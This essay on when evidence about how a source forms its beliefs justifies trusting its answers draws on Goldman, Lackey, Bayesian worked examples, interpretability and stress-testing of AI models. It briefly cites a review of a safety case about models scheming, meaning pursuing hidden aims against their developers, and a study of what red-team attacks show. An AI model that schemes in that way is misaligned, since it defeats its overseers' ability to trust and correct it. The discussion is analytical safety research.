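# Evidence about how a source forms its beliefs as a reason to trust its answers

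## What does it mean to trust a source because of how it forms its beliefs?

People take most of what they believe from sources they cannot check, such as doctors, reference books, measuring instruments and, increasingly, AI systems. Philosophers have long asked what could justify this. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether one man can tell a real doctor from somebody who only pretends to be one. One way to judge a source is to compare its past answers with the truth. Another is to examine what information it had and how it used that information to reach its answers. Epistemologists and AI researchers have not settled how much trust such an inspection can support when nobody can check the answers.

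In *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) gives the example of a driver who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed and hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and not facing the road. He no longer has that reason, even though he has not checked any description against a car and, for all he knows, they were all correct.

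Goldman's eyewitness example concerns a reason to trust a source rather than to distrust one. A juror hears two witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. She did not see it and has no opinion of her own about what happened, but she can learn from other people whether each witness was at the scene, and she can look at tests of their eyesight. This gives her some reason to prefer one account, though a weaker one than the driver had for giving up on the speaker. Someone who cannot see the cars has no way of describing them, while a witness with good eyes who was at the scene may still have looked away, misremembered, or be lying.

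The blindfold and the witness's whereabouts are process evidence, that is, evidence about how a source arrives at its answers. Outcome evidence comes from comparing a source's answers with known truths, and its main form is a track record. Both bear on reliability: the share of a source's answers that are true, for a stated kind of question and under stated conditions. The qualification matters. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, mentions a garage mechanic who tells only truths about her car but is wildly out on driving directions. Asking how reliable the mechanic is, full stop, has no useful answer. (Fricker mostly works with a stricter notion, on which a belief is reliable only if the believer could not easily have gone wrong by the same method. A share is easier to compare across people, instruments and machines.)

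The eye test is a mixed case because it gives the juror evidence about the witness's eyesight by comparing the witness's answers with letters the optician already knows. Goldman would probably not object, since he also did the most to develop process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

Process evidence is strong if it justifies high confidence in a source's answers to a kind of question for which nobody has checked any answers. It is weak if it changes confidence only slightly, or only when combined with a track record on the same kind of question. Much evidence falls between these, so the labels are most useful at the extremes. Learning that a speaker was blindfolded is very strong evidence against trusting the speaker. Strong evidence in a source's favour is harder to find. Suppose the juror learns that the witness has excellent eyesight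 and stood ten metres away in daylight. She can be highly confident in the testimony, even though nobody can replay the crime to check it. But she is relying on a lifetime of checking what people can see in daylight, so this may not really be an unchecked kind of question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a debate between reductionists, who hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and non-reductionists, who hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people say unless something counts against it. Evidence about how a speaker forms beliefs is relevant on either view, because it can supply the positive reasons and can also overturn the presumption. Goldman points out that when two experts contradict each other, a right to believe each of them doesn't help the hearer choose between them.

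### Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman's main concern is a novice who faces two disagreeing experts and has no opinions in their field that she trusts enough to judge them by. He lists five sources of evidence open to her, without claiming that the list is complete:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
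- appraisals of the experts by people who know the field, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

The track record is outcome evidence. Process evidence has no entry of its own, but it turns up inside the other four.

An expert who argues for a conclusion shows some of the reasoning behind it. A novice usually cannot judge the premises or how well they support the conclusion, so she cannot come to share the expert's reasons. But she may notice that one expert replies to every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer from this which of them knows more. Goldman uses R for the expert's reasons for the conclusion and R* for the novice's different reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. Most process evidence is of the R* type. Goldman admits that performance in debate is a delicate sign, because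 well-coached witnesses are quick and smooth too. In *Experts*, Grundmann doubts that it has any substantial weight, since a quack might do as well as a competent expert or better.

A credential shows that established members of a field found a trainee competent in its methods, which is evidence that the trainee follows a certain process. It doesn't show whether that process is sound, meaning that it tends to give true answers across a stated range of questions, and a sound process is what the novice wants. Grundmann observes that people have successfully taught astrology, phrenology and alchemy, and that their pupils could apply what they had learnt to new cases. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health professions, where credentials were common but Dawes's evidence cast serious doubt on the expertise.

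Goldman is at his most exact on agreement. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose that an expert X believes it and that a further expert, Y, does too. How far the novice should move towards H depends on a likelihood ratio: the probability of this evidence if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. For X alone the ratio is

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not-H).

Adding Y multiplies it by

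P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not-H).

If Y copies X, both probabilities in the multiplier are 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. The same is true if Y follows X 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to do so whether H is true or false. Suppose X believes H with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. A novice who starts at even odds should go to 75% on learning that X believes H. Y's agreement should then raise her to 90% if he is independent of X and has the same rates, but leave her at 75% if he copies X.

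To know how much weight to give a second opinion, the novice has to know how Y came to hold it. Y may have run a separate experiment or critically examined X's reasons. Y's track record doesn't show this, because a follower who always agrees with a guru has exactly the same record as the guru.

The last item on the list is a source's interests and biases. Goldman reports a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. A reader who learns this has grounds to give less weight to a company's favourable study, even without knowing whether the drug works. It is less clear how much less weight to give it, because companies may choose to sponsor research on the drugs that look most promising, in which case part of the gap is not due to bias.

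### Which answers ever become checkable

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but someone with no opinions in a field needs a way to tell which past answers were right. His solution is that a novice may be unable to assess a statement at one time but able to assess it at another. In the year 2000, for example, ordinary people could only guess whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, would have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone on the street there will be able to look up and see. Goldman calls a statement esoteric relative to the position of people who cannot assess it, and exoteric relative to the position of those who can. If a person keeps making esoteric statements that later prove correct, novices can conclude that the person must have some special way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is.

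Luck is a poor explanation for such a record when the questions have many possible answers. A doctor picks one medicine from tens of thousands. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a workable series of steps among indefinitely many possible ones.

A good track record can therefore support trust in a process that nobody can describe. Grundmann's example of the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, which he uses for a different purpose, is close to a pure case of this. Ramanujan found correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs. Other mathematicians had reason to take his next result seriously, and hardly any of that reason came from knowing how he reached his results.

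The method has what Grundmann calls "very tight limitations". It suits astrophysics, experimental physics and chemistry, but not history, politics, mathematics or philosophy, which are not predictive in the required sense. Even in physics, many predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople could not follow the result. Mathematics seems out of place among the unsuitable fields, because although mathematicians may not predict events, a proof lets other people check an answer step by step. A mathematical answer cannot be checked only if it has no proof or if no person or proof-checking program can follow its proof.

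Some questions in philosophy seem never to become exoteric. For example, non-experts will never be able to observe whether an act can be wrong if it harms nobody. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes Eric Schwitzgebel, who uses process evidence for this sort of question. Schwitzgebel holds that the fact that an expert human wrote a text is "evidence that the view is worth thinking about", and better evidence than a language model's having written it. This is a modest use of process evidence, because a view can be worth thinking about and still be false.

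Distant forecasts differ in how clearly the success of nearer ones supports them. Nearly everyone who read about Goldman's eclipse in 2001 will be dead by 2130, so they can't check that forecast themselves. It helps that astronomers forecast nearer eclipses by the same method and that people have watched those forecasts come true. A forecast of the world's political order in 2200 has no nearer forecasts that so plainly count as evidence for it.

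In research beyond human ability, an answer may be definite, and may come with an argument, but no human can follow the argument well enough to say whether it is right. Using some of these answers will show that they are right, as starting an engine shows that a repair worked, but others can't be checked this way. Prompted by comments from the mathematician Terence Tao, Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) describes a related class of problems, in which even a correct answer is insecure if people can't survey the steps behind it.

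Another weakness of track records is that they have to carry over from checked questions to unchecked ones. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus describes asking ChatGPT in 2023 about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science. The answer could be pretty good, but the answers to follow-up questions about a related thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by name, were often terrible. Magnus argues that it would be a coincidence if an ordinary source's competence ended just where the questioner's own knowledge did, but that we can't assume the same of a chatbot. That model is long obsolete, but the inference from checked topics to unchecked ones still needs some support, which strong process evidence, if there is any, would provide.

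### Stated methods, reasoning traces and internals

The easiest thing to inspect is a source's stated method, which is the account that the source, or the people behind it, give of how it works. Laboratory protocols and a forecasting service's technical documentation are examples. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a 2026 paper on trust in chatbots, gives the example of an AI-enabled washing machine that predicts when it will finish. People adjust their trust to their experience with the machine, which is outcome evidence, but they also understand well enough what it can and cannot do. A chatbot will answer questions about almost anything, and a general description of how chatbots work is little help in deciding which answers to believe. Stated methods can also be inaccurate, because people do not always do what they say they do.

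AI systems offer two further things to inspect, and understanding both requires some knowledge of how a language model works. A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its weights (the numbers it stores, often many billions) until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further, for instance on human ratings of its answers. When someone asks a question, the program converts the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute new numbers, called activations. The activations change with the text, while the weights stay the same. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

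Many models now write at some length before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model uses it when computing the answer, so it can affect the answer, much as writing down a subtotal helps with a long sum. The trace may leave out other things that affect the answer. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, which even a clear and sensible trace may not do.

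The weights and activations together are the model's internals. Goldman's list includes nothing like them. A developer can record every activation of a model, whereas no one can record every neuron of an astronomer at work, but it is hard to know what the recorded numbers mean. Magnus remarks that even someone who knew all the details of a chatbot could not sensibly estimate how likely its output is to be true. Interpretability research tries to do better by explaining a model's behaviour from its internals.

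Its practitioners often use three terms. A feature is a pattern of activation that represents something, such as a disease or a city. A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out a procedure. For example, a circuit might take the feature for a city and produce the feature for the country it is in. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to read some property from the model's activations.

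Magnus describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from games of Othello, a board game. The model became pretty good at suggesting legal moves, and the researchers found compelling evidence that it had an internal representation of the board. To look for such a representation with a probe, researchers record the activations at many points in many games and label each recording with the true state of a given square (black, white or empty). They then train the classifier on some of the games and test it on the others. If it does well, the activations contain information about the square. Showing that the model uses this information requires a further experiment, such as altering the activations and seeing whether the moves change.

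An interpretation of a model's internals is faithful if it matches the computation the model performs. Its faithfulness is independent of whether that computation is a sound way to form beliefs. For example, a historian can accurately describe how phrenologists judged character, but this doesn't make the phrenologists' judgments any more reliable.

### Forming a belief and reporting it

A juror who is satisfied that a witness saw the crime clearly still has to ask whether the witness is telling the truth. Fricker says false testimony comes about through either deceit or honest error, and evidence against one is not evidence against the other. *Testimonial Knowledge* (Graham, 2016) retells a case devised by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that separates the two completely. Because of a brain lesion, Bertha compulsively lies about the wild animals she sees, calling a deer a horse and a horse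 a deer. Her parents notice and take her to a surgeon, who cannot safely remove the lesion and so secretly makes another one, between her perceptions and her beliefs. Now when Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and, being a consistent liar, says "deer". Her statements about wild animals are nearly always right even though her beliefs about them are wrong.

A little arithmetic shows how much can hang on the reporting step. Take yes-or-no questions. Let b be the share of a source's beliefs that are true and r the share of its answers that match its beliefs, and assume that mismatches are equally common whether the belief is true or false. An answer is true if the source believes the truth and says so, or believes a falsehood and says the opposite. The share of true answers is then

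br + (1 − b)(1 − r).

Suppose that an inspection establishes beyond doubt that b is 0.95. If r is 1, then 95% of the answers are true. If r is 0.5 the figure falls to 50%, and if r is 0 it falls to 5%. An inspection of belief formation alone is compatible with all of these. Bertha after her operation has b and r both close to zero, which puts her near 100%. (With more than two animals her mistakes and her lies must also match up, as the surgeon saw to it that they do.)

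In this case, partial evidence about how a source forms its beliefs can be worse than none. Bertha's parents know about the lying but not about the second lesion. If they correct for the lying, they will form false beliefs from her true reports. Henry, who meets her on a trail and knows nothing of her history, learns from her that there is a deer nearby. Graham also gives an opposite case. A father knows that his son is well today and says so to the boy's grandmother, who is ill in hospital. He would have said the same if the boy were sick, to spare her, so his statement is not evidence that the boy is well, even though he knows it.

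Some philosophers deny that Henry gets testimonial knowledge from Bertha. They hold that when a speaker lacks knowledge, a hearer can learn from her only by treating her words as a natural sign, like smoke, and relying on background knowledge of what that sign indicates. Graham replies that Henry has no such background knowledge and responds to Bertha just as he would to anybody. This dispute is about what to call Henry's state and does not affect how reliable Bertha's statements are.

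Lackey, interviewed by Marshall in *on testimony*, describes a schoolteacher who rejects evolution but researches it carefully for her lessons, and reliably tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. In Lackey's words, "unreliable knowers may nonetheless be reliable testifiers". Someone deciding whether to trust the teacher's lessons would be misled by investigating her convictions, but not by investigating how she prepares the lessons.

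Accounts of trust in AI tend to keep both requirements. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), for example, requires both competence and virtuous behaviour, along with falsifiability. But the distinction between believing and saying assumes that the source has beliefs. Magnus holds that chatbots have none in the usual sense, and leaves the ultimate nature of belief open. A weaker sense is enough here, in which an AI system believes something if it has an internal state that represents that thing as true and guides what the system says and does. The Othello model's representation of the board would qualify if the model uses it to choose moves. Belief in this sense implies nothing about whether a system is conscious or understands anything.

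If a system has such a state, we need to find out both how often the state is correct and how often the text agrees with it. Some answers may be computed from the question without any such state. For these, "how the source forms its beliefs" can only mean how it produces the text.

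## How much can learning about a process raise confidence in its answers?

Suppose someone examines how a source reaches its answers and finds nothing wrong. How much more confident they should be in its next answer depends on how likely a bad process was to pass the same examination, and on how much worse that process's answers would have been. For simplicity, assume the source always says what it believes.

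Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities when new evidence comes in, gives the size of the change. Let S be the hypothesis that the source's process is sound, and suppose that an inspection ends in either a pass or a failure. Then

odds of S after a pass = odds of S before × P(pass | S) / P(pass | not-S).

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% equals odds of 3 to 1. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which Goldman used to weigh a second expert's agreement. If sound processes pass more often than unsound ones, this ratio is above 1 and a pass raises the probability of S. The ratio for a failure, P(fail | S) / P(fail | not-S), is then below 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, which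 a pass does only to the extent that unsound processes seldom pass.

### Two methods with the same track record

A source uses either a sound method or a shortcut, and the two are equally likely. On questions that people have checked, both methods are right 95% of the time. On unchecked questions, the sound method is still right 95% of the time, but the shortcut is right only 55% of the time. Before any inspection, confidence in an unchecked answer should be 75%, the average of the two rates.

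An inspector now examines the source. She passes 90% of sound methods and 20% of shortcuts. Picture 1,000 such sources, 500 of each kind. She passes 450 of the sound ones and 100 of the shortcuts, so about 82% of the sources that pass are sound. (Bayes' rule gives the same figure: the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which turns even odds into 4.5 to 1.) Confidence in an unchecked answer from a source that has passed is therefore

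0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.55 ≈ 0.88.

The sources that fail are 50 sound ones and 400 shortcuts. Only 11% of them are sound, and confidence in their unchecked answers drops to about 59%. Other inspectors would do better or worse:

| Sound methods that pass | Shortcuts that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| 90% | 2% | 94% | 59% |
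| 90% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 0% | 95% | 55% |

An inspector's approval is no evidence that a method is sound if she approves shortcuts just as readily. She is like the expert Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, who follows a colleague whether the colleague is right or wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour. If an attack works 90% of the time on both unsafe and safe models, its failure on a particular model is no evidence that the model is safe.

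The inspection is useful in the example because the track record can't distinguish the sound method from the shortcut. A record of 95 right answers out of 100 is equally probable with either, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a longer record of the same kind would not help. If the shortcut were right only 85% of the time on checked questions, the same record would favour the sound method by about 160 to 1, and confidence would be almost 95% before any inspection. Passing the inspection would then add about a fifth of a percentage point.

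Machine learning often produces rival processes with equal records. Researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine which of many possible models the training produces. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for training several models that perform about equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. It treats all but the simplest tasks as underspecified to some extent. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a case in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The model did this reliably, but it relied partly on actors' names, which were correlated with the verdicts in its data. When the researchers replaced a name with one that had the opposite association, the model's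 classification often flipped.

In this example, the value of a pass is limited mainly by how often the inspector passes shortcuts. If she passed every sound method instead of 90% of them, a pass would still leave confidence at 88%. The likelihood ratio for a pass cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of shortcuts that pass, so here it is at most 5. To raise confidence to 94%, she would have to cut her false passes to 2% of shortcuts.

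When DNA evidence first came to court, some experts testified that a false positive was impossible. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003) argue in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* that even a small probability of one can matter a great deal. Suppose that a stranger's DNA would match the sample one time in a billion, but that the laboratory wrongly reports a match one time in a thousand. The likelihood ratio for a reported match is then about a thousand, and making the one in a billion even smaller would barely raise it. Similarly, the error rate of the method used to study a model's internals limits how much even a detailed account of them can raise confidence in the model's answers.

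A pass from a perfect inspector, who passes every sound method and no shortcuts, raises confidence only to 95%, because the sound method is itself wrong one time in twenty. Similarly, if the best available method of forecasting some event is right 60% of the time, inspecting the forecaster can support at most 60% confidence. Going higher requires evidence about the particular answer, such as agreement from a second source that reached it independently.

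These figures are invented, and real inspections rarely come with pass rates. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a review of DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. But they gave no likelihood ratios in their main text, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. Overlapping items cannot each be counted in full, because they partly repeat the same information.

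### Which past cases resemble the new one?

The worked example assumes that the track record doesn't distinguish between the methods. Queloz and Beckmann argue that track records have a more general weakness. They imagine a doctor who asks an AI model for a diagnosis in a puzzling case. The model scores 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnoses, but a model that relies on shortcuts could have the same score, so the doctor would like to know how the model has done on cases like this one. Symptoms are an unreliable guide to which cases those are, because different diseases can produce the same symptoms and one disease can look quite different in two patients. The causal structure of the disease determines which past cases are relevantly similar, and if the doctor knew that structure, she would not need to ask the model.

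Queloz and Beckmann conclude that trust in an answer to a new case must rest on something that persists from the old cases to the new one. They look for this in the process inside the model that produces its outputs.

The same difficulty affects rules for when to defer to AI. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes an argument from track records that people who mix their own judgment with a more reliable system's risk becoming less accurate. Lange gives the user's own reasons a larger role, and says users should withhold or revisit their deference if a question lies outside the system's validated domain. A doctor can apply this rule to an ordinary patient, but may be unable to tell whether a baffling case is inside the domain.

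However, this argument proves less than it may seem to, because the doctor can put her patient in a useful class without knowing the disease. The hospital could list all the cases that its doctors found puzzling enough to refer to the model, and note which diagnoses turned out to be correct. If the model was right in 70% of them, then 70% is a reasonable starting point for the next puzzling referral. This figure is an average, so it may hide a group of patients for whom the model is nearly always wrong. Such a track record is still useful, but the hospital can't compile one where it can never find out which diagnoses were correct.

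Looking inside the model does not settle the question of similarity either. The film-review model's reliance on actors' names also persisted from one review to the next. The doctor needs a sound process that this particular case triggers, and Queloz and Beckmann accordingly say that a claim about a model's understanding must specify the range of cases it covers. Still, the question has become easier to investigate, because researchers can record what the model computes when it reads about this patient, whereas nobody can look up whether its answer will turn out to be right.

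### Can testing do the same work?

An obvious reply to Queloz and Beckmann is that developers can go beyond a single benchmark by varying the questions, changing the conditions and having people try to break the model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls such evaluations stress tests. They use specially designed inputs to check whether a model behaves as it should, and they have often uncovered failures that ordinary tests on held-out data missed.

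The reply is a good one, as the worked example shows. Suppose testers find some questions with known answers on which the shortcut does as badly as it does on the unchecked ones. Each right answer then multiplies the odds that the source uses the sound method by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. Three right answers multiply the odds by about 5, which is more than a pass from the inspector did. If the source gets nineteen out of twenty right, the odds go up by a factor of more than 3,000.

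Kaur makes a similar comparison between a fixed list of prompts and an adaptive campaign, in which an expert chooses each prompt in the light of the model's previous responses. Suppose such a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. Now take a fixed benchmark on which an unsafe model does harm once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one does so half as often. It would need about 4,400 prompts without a single harmful response to provide as much evidence. (The rates are illustrative. Kaur also warns against counting the hundred prompts of one campaign as a hundred trials, since they all depend on one another.)

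But testers have to guess where a shortcut would go wrong, and they need to know the right answers there. A tester who suspects that a model relies on actors' names can swap the names, but one who doesn't suspect this may try misspellings, long reviews and foreign films without ever changing a name. If nobody can check the answers to the questions that matter, testers have to use similar questions and hope they are similar enough. Kaur shows that a clean result on one population of questions puts no limit on the failure rate in another unless some assumption links the two. The failures could all be on questions that the tests rarely include and users constantly ask. *Predicting is not Understanding* adds that a model can do well on unfamiliar data by accident.

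Evidence about the process can help with both problems by suggesting which tests to run and by giving some support to the assumption that links the tested questions to the untested ones. A method can also combine the two kinds of evidence. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, mentions a method that Hinns and colleagues proposed for detecting underspecification, which compares the explanations produced by several models from the same training procedure.

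Testing can also catch faults that an inspection misses. Queloz and Beckmann describe a model that Vafa and colleagues trained on the routes of Manhattan taxis. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but its performance fell sharply when the researchers forced the taxi onto detours at three quarters of its turns. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later examined its activations, however, and found a faithful map of Manhattan. The errors came from the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position on the map, which worked on ordinary routes and broke down on harder ones. An inspector who stopped after finding the map would have passed the model. The detour test showed that the model was unreliable on detours, and running it required no knowledge of the model's internals.

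Queloz and Beckmann allow that behavioural tests give some hint, though not conclusive evidence, of whether a sound process is at work. This understates the evidence when the tests distinguish well between the rival processes, but it seems about right when nobody has a clear idea of what the rivals are.

The questions that testers can check are also not a representative sample of the questions people care about. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks where success is easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. They say that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks. A track record built from such tests contains almost no results on open-ended tasks.

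Their evidence is a study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers, both submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an AI agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The sample is very small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. A repeat of one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failings, and the team plans further runs with newer models.

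A kind of outcome evidence exposed the gap here, and it took a lot of work to get. The graders could judge the answers because they had spent months on the same questions. But some of the problems could be seen without knowing any answers. The agents proposed promising hypotheses and then rejected them based on small or synthetic datasets. Anyone who reads this in the logs has a reason to discount the negative result, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the faults that the human experts later found.

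### Does finding a flaw weigh more than finding none?

Process evidence can be as good at building trust as at destroying it, although it was not in the cases of Goldman's driver and the juror. The driver lost his reason to believe the speaker as soon as he saw the blindfold, while the juror gained only a little from learning that a witness had good eyesight.

In the worked example, a pass raised confidence by 13 percentage points and a failure lowered it by 16. Failure had the larger effect because it was slightly less common. Confidence before an inspection must equal the average of the confidence levels that could follow it, weighted by the probability of each result. Otherwise, there would be reason to change one's mind before seeing the result. The less expected result therefore moves confidence further. Suppose a source has only a 10% chance of using the sound method, so that confidence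 in its unchecked answers starts at 59%. A pass from the same inspector raises confidence to 68%, while a failure lowers it to just under 56%.

The inspector's error rates matter too. Suppose she is very strict and passes only 20% of sound methods and 1% of shortcuts. If the method is equally likely to be sound or a shortcut, a pass raises confidence in the answer from 75% to 93%, while a failure lowers it only to 73%, because she fails most sound methods too. People who search a model's internals for flaws can be this strict without noticing. Queloz and Beckmann report that when a Claude model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is around 92 and another works out only that it ends in 5. Together the pathways give 95, but an inspector who found only the rough estimate would conclude that the model was guessing. Queloz and Beckmann think it a fallacy to infer from the presence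 of a simple heuristic that the whole process is unsound.

Kaur calculates that, in tests of behaviour, the relative weight of a harmful response and a clean run depends on how rare failures are. In the example, a benchmark has 520 prompts, and the model does harm either at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, one harmful response nearly doubles the odds that the higher rate is correct, while a clean run lowers them by less than 3%. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean run divides those odds by almost 14. Even a single harmful response then counts in the model's favour, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. The two results shift the odds equally, in opposite directions, when the higher rate is roughly 1.3 in 1,000.

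The intuition about the blindfold does hold for claims that a single case can settle. For instance, one reproducible example of a particular harmful output comes close to proving that a model can produce it, but not seeing that output in any feasible number of tests is hardly any evidence that the model can't.

Soundness often resembles this, because it needs several things to go right together. Queloz and Beckmann require that a sound circuit be present in the model, active, correctly applied to the case and in control of the output. Suppose the sound method in the worked example depends on four such conditions, which are independent and equally likely to hold. Each must then have about an 84% chance of holding for all four to have a 50% chance of holding together. An inspector who never makes mistakes checks one of them. If it fails, the source is using the shortcut, and confidence falls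 from 75% to 55%. If it holds, confidence rises only to 79%. If the others also hold, checking them in turn raises confidence to 83%, 89% and finally 95%. Each successful check adds little because the condition was already likely to hold, but a failure at any point lowers confidence to 55%.

The imbalance reverses if any one of several mechanisms could produce the answer on its own. Queloz and Beckmann cite Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 and found multiple circuits for the same task, each sufficient to perform it and with very little overlap between them. In a model like that, an idle or broken circuit is weak evidence against the answer, because another may be producing it. One sound circuit is enough reason to trust the answer if it controls the output.

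## Does evidence about a process depend on checked answers after all?

The inspector in the worked example could raise confidence in unchecked answers only because the example supplied each method's success rate on such questions. In practice, someone has to find those rates. The obvious way is to check some answers, but nobody can do that here.

Written out, the inference from process to answer is short:

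1. The source used process P to reach its answer.
2. P is reliable on questions of this kind.
3. So the answer is probably true.

Inspecting a source mainly supports the first premise, that the source used P. Suppose the inspector is certain of this, but thinks it only 60% likely that P is right 95% of the time on such questions, and otherwise expects P to be right half the time. Her confidence in a yes-or-no answer should be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%, and further evidence that the source used P cannot raise it.

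People who lack checked answers can support the second premise with P's successes on other questions, its similarity to methods they already accept, an explanation of why evolution or training would have made P reliable, or a proof that P is sound. All four kinds of support depend on checked answers at some point, though not always at the same one.

### Successes on other questions

In 1609 Galileo showed Venetian dignitaries ships through his telescope about two hours before they could see them with the naked eye. Anyone who doubted the instrument could wait for the ship to come into view. A few months later he saw moons around Jupiter, which no one could check by eye. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, notes that astronomers of the time did not know how their lenses magnified. Their trust in what the telescope showed of Jupiter came from checked answers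 on Earth and the assumption that it worked the same way on the sky. Martin Horky, who tried Galileo's telescope in Bologna in 1610, rejected that assumption. He wrote to Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on Earth but deceived in the heavens, where it showed some stars double.

So this route needs checked answers in a neighbouring domain and a reason to think that P carries over. Duede thinks we have a much better reason for instruments such as thermometers and Geiger counters, which exploit a physical process, than for deep learning models (neural networks with many layers). Mercury expands with heat whatever anyone believes about it. Duede says no direct causal connection between the world and a deep learning model produces the model's output. This seems wrong as stated, since a tumour affects a scan and the scan affects the model's output. The difference is that physicists can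 say which changes in circumstances would make a thermometer inaccurate, and nobody can yet say this for most learned functions.

Duede also argues that success on held-out test data is not enough by itself to justify belief in a model's reliability. The reasons include underspecification and the fact that, in many fields, unusual events are individually rare but common taken together. Suppose that a tenth of a model's cases come from 10,000 different odd situations, all equally frequent. A random test of 1,000 cases will contain about 100 odd ones, so it will cover only about 1% of the situations. Those 100 cases are still a fair sample of the odd ones, so if the model gets 90 of them right, it probably gets about 90% of the others right too. The test is less useful when the new questions come from a different mix, or when a mistake in a few of the situations would be very serious.

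A different mix may be what defeated Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommends cancer treatments. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, says that it gave accurate results for patients in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched, or came close to, the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Durán's moral is that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. (Agreement with local doctors is not the same as truth, and Durán also mentions reports that IBM had exaggerated what the system could do.)

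### Likeness to accepted methods

BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, looks for drugs by searching a graph that links them to genes and diseases, using a standard technique called best-first search. Durán counts the technique's past success elsewhere in the system's favour. The answers checked in those cases came from earlier programs, and they count as evidence for BenevolentAI because it resembles those programs.

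The resemblance has to be in whatever made the earlier programs succeed. Phrenologists measured heads with callipers, as anatomists did, but this did not make their conclusions about character any more reliable. To know which resemblances matter, people need either a theory of why the accepted method works or checked results from variations on it that show which changes make it fail.

### What selection rewards

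An animal that often misjudges the distance to a cliff edge leaves few descendants. This is a fairly good reason to expect eyesight to be reliable about nearby objects, even if nobody has compared what people see with a list of correct answers. But selection can explain this reliability only because animals' judgments were in effect checked, by whether the animals survived. It supports trusting eyesight on the sort of question that our ancestors' lives depended on, but provides little evidence either way about, say, human intuitions about infinity. Even on questions that mattered for survival, selection favours useful beliefs, which can be false, because fleeing from ten harmless rustles harms an animal less than ignoring one leopard.

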